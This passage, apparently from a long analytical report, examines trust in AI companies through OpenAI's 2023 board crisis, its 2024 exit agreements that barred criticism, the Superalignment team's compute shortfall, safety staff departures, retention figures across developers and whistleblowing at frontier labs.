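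Taylor and Summers chose the law firm and oversaw the review. They owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in a finding that supported the settlement. Outsiders could not check the summary against the full report. The new board also added three directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. By then the directors were already seriously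 discussing whether to dismiss him.

Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* also reports her claim that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If true, this is more serious than the ChatGPT example, because OpenAI's staff had treated ChatGPT as a minor research release, while the 2019 structure depended on the board knowing which directors had money at stake.

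Toner had lost her own seat in the dispute and had an obvious interest in justifying the dismissal, but some of her account has outside support. Transformer notes that earlier reporting in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal matched what she said about the attempt to remove her. The New Yorker investigation later described about seventy pages of messages, personnel documents and commentary that Sutskever had sent to fellow directors in autumn 2023. "Lying" was the first item on Sutskever's list of Altman's patterns of behaviour, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of that article.

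Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to PYMNTS. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause, because the directors might have had no particular worry about any product and still have decided that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about how the company checked its products. That would matter a great deal for OpenAI's credibility on safety, since outsiders have to rely on the same management and know less than the board did. In The Economist, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

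### Why the staff sided with Altman

In the experiments on broken trust, even an unproven accusation lowered people's opinion of the accused. OpenAI's employees instead turned against the accusers, partly because they had worked with Altman and had other evidence about him, and partly because the accusation was vague.

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing particulars could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee was 90% sure Altman was honest, and that a board would make a vague public accusation against 30% of dishonest chief executives and, through rivalry or misjudgement, 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 chief executives, 900 of them honest, 90 honest and 30 dishonest ones would face the accusation, so the employee should still think Altman 75% likely to be honest. If the board had instead produced documents of a kind that would turn up for 60% of dishonest executives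 and only 2% of honest ones, that figure would fall to 23%.

The letter supports this explanation. Its signatories complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. They said the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", but did not argue that Altman had been candid. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, they were questioning the board's ability and benevolence. By Monday the board itself had been accused and said nothing in public, a response that worked badly in the experiments on silence.

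According to *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. That explains why they did not warn anyone beforehand, but not why they gave staff no evidence afterwards.

Some senior people were loyal enough to Altman to resign before they had any assurance of a job at Microsoft, but loyalty explains the last few hundred signatures less convincingly. Sutskever signed the letter despite having written the memos accusing Altman, and he later testified under oath about his doubts. A signature therefore did not prove that the signatory thought Altman was honest. Some may also have signed out of fear. In *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*, Toner describes people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what might happen to them. That is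 her interpretation, and it would be hard to test.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees who held shares therefore had a strong reason to want him back quickly, whatever they thought of his honesty. The 2019 agreements were meant to withstand this kind of pressure. But nobody has published figures comparing employees who had shares to sell with those who did not, and because only 23 people did not sign, there would be little to compare.

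Fear that the company would collapse best explains how quickly the number of signatures grew. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The letter accused the board of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who refused to sign risked staying behind at an empty company. Microsoft's offer made signing fairly safe, and Salesforce's chief executive had also offered to match the pay of anyone who left.

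The lack of evidence and the fear of collapse probably explain most of the near-unanimity among employees, with the share sale adding to the fear for those who had equity. Employees could have acted for these reasons and still thought dishonesty mattered, so the episode is weak evidence against the theory that dishonesty damages trust more than incompetence does. It shows that an accusation of dishonesty can fail to damage the accused if the accuser looks incompetent and the people judging the accusation would lose a lot by acting on it.

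### Customers and the public

Business customers began looking at alternatives at once, though the product had not got worse. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic over the weekend, according to a single source quoted by The Information, and others approached Google and Cohere. *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023) explained that OpenAI might be unable to keep its services running or develop new ones without its staff. News about the company's internal affairs thus raised doubts about its ability to deliver, without necessarily changing anyone's view of its honesty.

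On his return, Altman said OpenAI had not lost a single customer. Companies could have made the enquiries to rivals without cancelling their contracts, and some may have become less dependent on OpenAI without leaving. *ChatGPT Competitors See Opportunity in Management Churn* quotes Brian Woodring, chief information officer of Rocket Mortgage, as saying that the crisis had not changed his firm's AI strategy and that the firm remained extremely confident in OpenAI but was well prepared to switch.

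Startup Snapshot's *How Open is OpenAI?* (2023) surveyed 166 founders, investors and other technology insiders between 20 and 23 November. Of these, 54% said they now saw more risk in using OpenAI's products, though only 11% said the risk had grown dramatically. Among founders, 35% reported at least some uncertainty about using its technology and 53% reported none. Respondents rated their prior awareness that the board could fire Altman at an average of only 5 out of 10, so even in this group many had not understood the safeguard OpenAI had advertised since 2019. The respondents came from Startup Snapshot's own network, and there was no earlier round of the survey for comparison.

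The public's views are harder to establish. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for government regulation of AI, surveyed 1,238 registered US voters on 29 and 30 November. In its *New Poll*, 59% said the turmoil at OpenAI increased the need for such regulation and 13% said it reduced that need. The question described the turmoil and asked what it implied, so the answers don't measure how many respondents had already noticed it or had come to trust OpenAI less.

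Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit posts expressing distrust of generative AI spiked in late 2023. They associate the spike with OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where the company announced new products. Because their data are monthly, they cannot separate the effect of the conference from that of Sam Altman's dismissal eleven days later. However, posts about dishonesty stayed rare throughout the study period, even when public debate was most intense. If the board's accusation had greatly changed how Reddit users talked about AI, those posts should have become more common. The classifiers had difficulty recognising dishonesty, though, which could have hidden a small increase.

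## The exit agreements that barred criticism, 2024

When OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour in November 2023, it published no evidence. In May 2024, the news site Vox published contracts that OpenAI had used to keep former staff quiet. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the arrangement within a week of Vox's first report.

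### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. According to Vox, this equity often made up most of what employees expected to earn. Employees could not sell it on a stock market, so they had to wait for a tender offer, a round of sales that OpenAI organised.

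OpenAI set the first condition in a contract that governed the units, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company over anything that had happened up to then. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones. The clause did not mention criticism, but it let OpenAI decide what wording to accept in the release.

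The release itself contained the ban on criticism. In it, departing employees promised not to make any disparaging or derogatory statement, to anyone, that was "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" (OpenAI, 2024). The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, and it had no end date and no exception for true statements. Employees also agreed to keep the terms secret forever from everyone but their lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people talked. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. In exchange, employees got nothing beyond the vested units they already had.

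Departing employees had seven days to sign the release before it expired. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied by email, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", Vox reported. Another declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. The 2023 contract gave OpenAI the power to choose who could sell, and units he could not sell would be worth little to him while the company stayed private.

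Former staff already had worse terms in these tender offers. In June 2024, CNBC reported that in at least two of the three offers to date, they could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current staff. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox that former employees could sell "at the same price" wherever they worked, but didn't say how much they could sell. Former staff still depended on OpenAI's tender offers long after the ban on criticism ended. Fortune (July 2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who was "stressing" about locked-up vested equity that made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

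### One leaver's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the release. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. In a forum thread started by the pseudonymous user simeon_c, he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have cut the family's wealth from about $2 million to $300,000.

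Giving up the money preserved only his freedom to criticise OpenAI, because a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing the company's secrets. He wrote in the thread that he was not yet sure what he would want to say about OpenAI, or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Someone in his position had a week to decide whether to give up a large sum to keep a right they might never want to use. Vox found that most former employees gave in. Those with the most equity were presumably senior or long-serving, so the threat of losing it would have been strongest against the people who knew the most.

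Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he meant his criticism. It was a costly signal, an act that an insincere person would find too expensive, and someone with a mild grudge would hardly have risked most of his family's money. He could still have been wrong about how dangerous OpenAI's work was.

### The exposure in May 2024

The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson then told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources had understood the policy differently. When she asked whether it had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

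The next day, Altman acknowledged on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said OpenAI had never used. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

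On 22 May, Vox published documents that executives had signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release containing the ban on criticism. All three signatures on the signature page of the 2023 contract were Altman's.

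The following day, OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC (2024), promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and not to enforce the ban on criticism. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which each side had promised not to disparage the other. The release therefore covered a majority of past employees but not necessarily all, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

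The memo left open who could sell shares. In June, OpenAI changed its policy to let current and former employees take part equally in tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In December, Fortune (2024) noted that the looser rules might let Dario Amodei and other Anthropic leaders sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

The documents prove that the threat existed, that OpenAI's representatives used it to rush departing employees, and that executives signed the papers, but not that Altman knew about the threat. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of the 2023 contract, and chief executives sign many long documents they have not read. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) reported that people in the technology industry were still sceptical. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because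 his letter was little more than a page long and stated the condition plainly. The documents also don't show why OpenAI wanted the ban. It may have wanted to hide safety problems, or its lawyers may have been guarding against any bad publicity.

If Altman knew about the clause, he lied while apologising and damaged trust in his honesty. Otherwise, he managed badly, which damaged trust in his competence, and admitted it. His statement presented the clause as an oversight, the kind of fault for which an apology worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Outsiders can judge the company without knowing which is true, because people at OpenAI refused departing employees more time and tried a second threat when the first met resistance. Vox could not establish who had authorised the second threat.

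### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates US financial markets and pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower reward. They also said the ban on disparagement had no exception for reports to the SEC.

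The exit papers that Vox published only partly support the complaint. They expressly allowed departing employees to file charges with government agencies and give them information. But employees had to waive any money from claims an agency might pursue on their behalf, and any further payment from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. The SEC pays rewards from its own fund, so OpenAI could argue that neither waiver covered those rewards. An employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer might easily have thought they did. The complaint also concerned other agreements, which may have had different terms.

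OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senators questioned the company about the agreements that summer, but the SEC announced no action over the complaint in the months that followed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, after another user alleged it there. He wrote that Anthropic had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June, ten days after Vox published the OpenAI papers. McCandlish said that people who had signed were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.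 He also said some earlier agreements had been unclear about disclosure. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence.

According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied these terms to vested equity. Severance is extra pay, so employees who refused it kept everything they had already earned. That put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's threat did. But outsiders who did not know about the agreements could still have misread the silence of Anthropic's former staff.

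Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held some UK staff to non-compete terms of up to a year, during which it paid them not to work for a rival. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. A non-compete does not stop anyone from criticising their former employer, but it makes leaving less attractive, so a low number of resignations is weaker evidence that staff are content.

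### Why this case is the cleanest test

ChatGPT worked as well after Piper's report as before, and OpenAI did not dispute what the contracts said. Anyone who trusted the company less because of the contracts was therefore reacting to its conduct, not to a faulty product. The contracts also suppressed the evidence outsiders most needed, testimony from former employees.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the agreements could have distorted an outsider's judgement. Suppose the outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have serious hidden safety problems or none. Twenty employees leave, and nobody complains. If each had an independent 20% chance of speaking up about serious problems, all 20 would stay silent only about 1% of the time. Assuming that nobody complains about a company without such problems, the outsider's estimated probability of serious problems should fall from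 50% to about 1%.

Now suppose that a threat to their equity cuts each departing employee's chance of speaking up to 1%. All 20 would then stay silent 82% of the time even if the problems were serious, so the outsider's estimate of the chance of serious problems should fall only to 45%. But an outsider unaware of the threat will still estimate that chance at 1%. The ban on criticism removed a warning, and because departing employees also could not reveal the agreement, outsiders could go on treating their silence as reassurance.

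The threat to vested equity set OpenAI's exit agreements apart, and the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes described it to Vox as "egregious and unusual". A defender of OpenAI could reply that non-disparagement clauses are common in business and that the company never enforced this one. The first point has some force, since Anthropic used such terms as well.

The lack of enforcement is a weaker defence, because OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel anyone's equity if the threat had led every departing employee to sign and keep quiet. Those employees could not know that OpenAI would never carry out the threat.

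The timing makes it hard to measure how the public reacted to the exit agreements. In the same few weeks, the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, senior safety staff resigned, and reports emerged that the company had not given its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised (Fortune, 2024). A poll taken that month could not have separated the effect of the agreements from the effects of these other stories.

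Employees' reaction is clearer. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company, and Bloomberg's source said that some employees objected specifically to the link between non-disparagement and their shares. Within a week, OpenAI gave up a provision it had kept for five years. Many of the same people had demanded Altman's return six months earlier, when they had seen no evidence against him and his dismissal threatened a share sale. This time they had documents, and the threat to their equity came from the company. They may have been as angry about their pay as about the secrecy.

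Even after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, their silence was hard to interpret, because few of them had publicly confirmed their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared. The article describes how some companies prepared for secret government warrants by stating on their websites that they had never had to hand over client data, a statement they could delete if that changed. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI could likewise say so publicly, and outsiders would then know not to treat the silence of the others as reassuring.

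## Safety staff who left, and what staff movements show, 2024 to 2026

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week that Vox exposed the company's exit agreements. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had publicly promised it a large amount of computing power. Days after the resignations, people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to that amount.

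### A promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction and said that nobody yet knew how to steer it. OpenAI aimed to solve this problem in four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models). The announcement also advertised jobs on the team to researchers, so the promise was partly an offer to future staff.

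The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it would not grow as OpenAI bought more. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, the promise would come to 20 units out of 1,500, or about 1.3%.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it got far less than 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

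OpenAI had three possible defences that it did not make to Kahn. One source told him that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, so most of it might have been due in the fourth year. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, which might have let OpenAI count work done elsewhere. And less than one of the four years had passed, so the company could still have kept its word. But it disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work.

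The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start. The first account would mean that OpenAI's most important safety research depended on one executive's standing. The second would reflect worse on OpenAI's integrity, because it would mean the company was failing to keep its promise soon after making it.

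In a public explanation of his resignation, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He thought the company should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models, and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

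Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, and that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But he had written the memos accusing Altman of lying, so a polite farewell is poor evidence that someone trusts the company.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman promised rigorous testing and said it would be fine if safety work delayed releases. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but the statement did not mention the 20% commitment, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had dropped it, reinterpreted it or still meant to keep it.

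### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

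The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise concerns publicly too, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

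The fourth demand requires the most of a company, because an employee might misjudge whether the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted to remain free to go public until then.

| Company | Current staff | Former staff | Anonymous signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 0 |

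All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, as did two of the seven former ones, although OpenAI had promised twelve days earlier not to enforce its ban on criticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. Nobody then at Anthropic, Meta or xAI signed by name, but that doesn't show their staff were content, since the letter may have circulated among people who knew one another.

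OpenAI told Computer Weekly that staff already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and company safety leaders. Neither is the independent outside body the letter requested. The company also said that 92% of the Fortune 500 used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe. Their use of these tools is little evidence of how carefully OpenAI is preparing for systems it has not yet released.

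### The reasons people gave

In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI working on long-term AGI safety had left by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them. The co-founder John Schulman, who was among those who left, had said publicly that he was joining Anthropic to do hands-on alignment research and that OpenAI had not failed to support such work. A count of departures therefore overstates how many people left in protest.

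Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. He had been advising its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to be independent and to publish more freely, and that he had done much of what he set out to do. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but those at OpenAI had become too much for him. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He still recommended working there to most people who could.

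OpenAI closed Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy there, resigned soon afterwards. She told colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside. Brundage had arranged to hand some of his projects to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded that team too and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

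In under two years, OpenAI had closed three teams whose brief was long-term safety or the company's mission. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But outsiders can no longer identify a leader responsible for the work, or compare a team's resources with what the company promised it.

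The economic researchers from Brundage's group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. Wired reported in December 2025 that one of them, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the team was drifting from research into advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon replied to staff that a company putting AI into the world had to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. Fortune (2024) reported that another former researcher, Suchir Balaji, alleged that OpenAI broke copyright law when it trained its models.

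Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, because she did not believe its promise about how it would manage them. She wrote in The New York Times that she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated rules but doubted that later ones would, because the revenue would give the company a strong reason to override the rules.

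The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving, in part to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). In his farewell letter, he also wrote that he and the organisation found it hard to let their values govern their actions. Axios reported that many xAI employees announced departures that week too. Elon Musk said he had reorganised the company and parted with some people, so not all of them had chosen to go. The best-known people to leave Google DeepMind included David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and left to found a start-up.

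| Main reason given at the time | Who gave it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust in the leaders or their promises | Kokotajlo, Hitzig | 2 |
| Objected to the company's priorities or conduct | Leike, Balaji, Cunningham | 3 |
| Wanted independence, different work or a new venture | Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage, Campbell, Sharma, Silver | 6 |
| Declined to give a reason | William Saunders | 1 |

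Two of these 12 people said explicitly that they had lost trust. The count rises to five if it includes objections to priorities and conduct. Some of the others may have kept quiet about their doubts. Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who quit in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why, while OpenAI's ban on criticism was still in force. He signed the Right to Warn letter that June. All 12 were prominent enough to attract attention, so the proportions may not hold for leavers in general.

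Losing trust in a company's leaders and disagreeing with its safety policy are different reasons for leaving, though news reports often treat them as one. One former OpenAI employee wrote in a forum discussion that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies were not. Giving safety teams more computing power could answer Leike's complaint, but it would do little for someone who no longer believes what the company's leaders say.

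### Retention and movement between developers

Figures on hiring cover thousands of people but do not record why they moved. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. It left out xAI as too new, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Zeki excluded managers and non-technical staff, so it would miss some of the team leaders and policy specialists whose resignations made the news.

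| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

SignalFire's analysis of 2023 and 2024 found that OpenAI kept a smaller share of its employees than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but about the same share as Meta. That period included the board crisis and the exposure of the exit agreements. If these events had destroyed ordinary employees' trust, and those employees had felt free to leave, OpenAI's retention should have been worse than a typical large technology company's.

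Anthropic's 22 arrivals per departure partly reflect its rapid growth. A company that started a year with 100 people would lose about 21 people that year at OpenAI's growth rate of 97% and ratio of 5.7 arrivals per departure, and about 7 at Anthropic's growth rate and ratio. This suggests that people left OpenAI about three times as fast as Anthropic, rather than the four times implied by the raw ratios. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025.

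SignalFire found that engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Company size could explain part of this if the ratios compare numbers of people rather than shares of staff. For example, if 1% of engineers moved each way between a company with 2,000 engineers and a rival with 500, 20 would go one way and 5 the other, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

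Trust in Anthropic's conduct may explain some of the movement, but pay, shares and product quality are at least as plausible explanations. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If researchers had mainly wanted a company they trusted to act in the public interest, Meta would be a surprising second choice, because Facebook, as it was then called, came far behind Google in the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

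SignalFire suggests that Anthropic attracts engineers because it offers autonomy and flexible work, and because many of them like using its model, Claude. Claude's appeal concerns Anthropic's ability, not its integrity. Product quality probably influences where engineers in general work at least as much as revelations about conduct do. But the safety researchers who explained their departures hardly mentioned product quality.

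An employee who refuses a much better offer gives stronger evidence of trust than one who merely stays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's highest offers and that employees were staying anyway, according to OODAloop. But this is their employer's account, and their shares in a fast-growing company gave them another reason to stay. Fortune (2025) noted that rivals were using very high pay and strict non-compete terms to keep researchers, and these may also have raised DeepMind's retention.

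SignalFire later put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%. This means little without the rates at its rivals, and people who already distrust a company are unlikely to apply to it. SignalFire's newest talent report (2026) describes how staffing at AI developers has come to resemble staffing at big technology companies, but it has no new figures on retention or movement between developers. SignalFire's latest retention figures are therefore from 2025 and cannot show any effect of the events of 2026.

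### Whether staff would speak up

An employee may be happy to stay at a company and still be afraid to report a problem there. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many did not know or understand their employer's procedures for raising concerns. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

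AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. When AIWI began campaigning on the issue in 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six developers that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after the uproar over its exit agreements.

AIWI and Coventry University have also run an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not rank companies. This protects respondents, but it means the survey is unlikely to show whether OpenAI's staff trust their employer less than Anthropic's staff do.

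*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study that estimated that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety and attributed their silence to fear for their reputations. Many AI workers are not employed by frontier developers, so the figure may not apply to those companies. That same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who disputed their dismissal. This is very unlikely to have made its staff less cautious about raising safety concerns.

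Insiders at AI companies who speak up usually hide their names. Of the 22 cases AIWI has documented, 16 (73%) were anonymous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and found that only 13% of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. Reporting harmed the careers of around half of all the whistleblowers it studied. The two collections are not strictly comparable, because well-documented historical cases tend to be those where the whistleblower was named publicly. Still, the difference is consistent with the fears AIWI's interviewees described.

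### Leavers and stayers

Resignation letters would make almost any company look bad, because people who have lost faith in a company are more likely to leave it and to talk to reporters. Most of OpenAI's staff stayed, but its safety researchers left much faster than normal turnover would predict. If 67% of employees are still at OpenAI after two years, about 18% leave each year, and a group of 30 should lose five or six people a year. By Kokotajlo's estimate, the AGI safety group lost about 14 in roughly eight months. He chose whom to count, and OpenAI had closed the team that many of them belonged to, but neither point easily explains so large a difference.

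Company-wide figures can hide a loss of safety staff because safety teams are small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Safety staff's testimony is better evidence about safety than the fact that many more salespeople and engineers have stayed, because those employees may never have had to request computing resources for safety work.

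Goldman noted that several prominent researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the safety community's fears of AI were overblown. If those researchers are right, Leike and Kokotajlo were wrong about the danger, but they could still be right that OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests. Their testimony about the refusals is what bears on whether to believe the company's next promise.

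Those who stay are also a selected group. They include people who trust the company, are waiting for their shares to vest, or think they can do more good from inside. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and the incentives at a company shape what its staff consider reasonable, so those who remain may agree with one another more over time.

Staff who stay may also be worried. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff who remained publicly endorsed his warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too dangerous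 to release. An employee could have that fear and still trust the company if they expected its leaders not to release the models.

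## Product controversies that exposed internal decisions, 2024 to 2026

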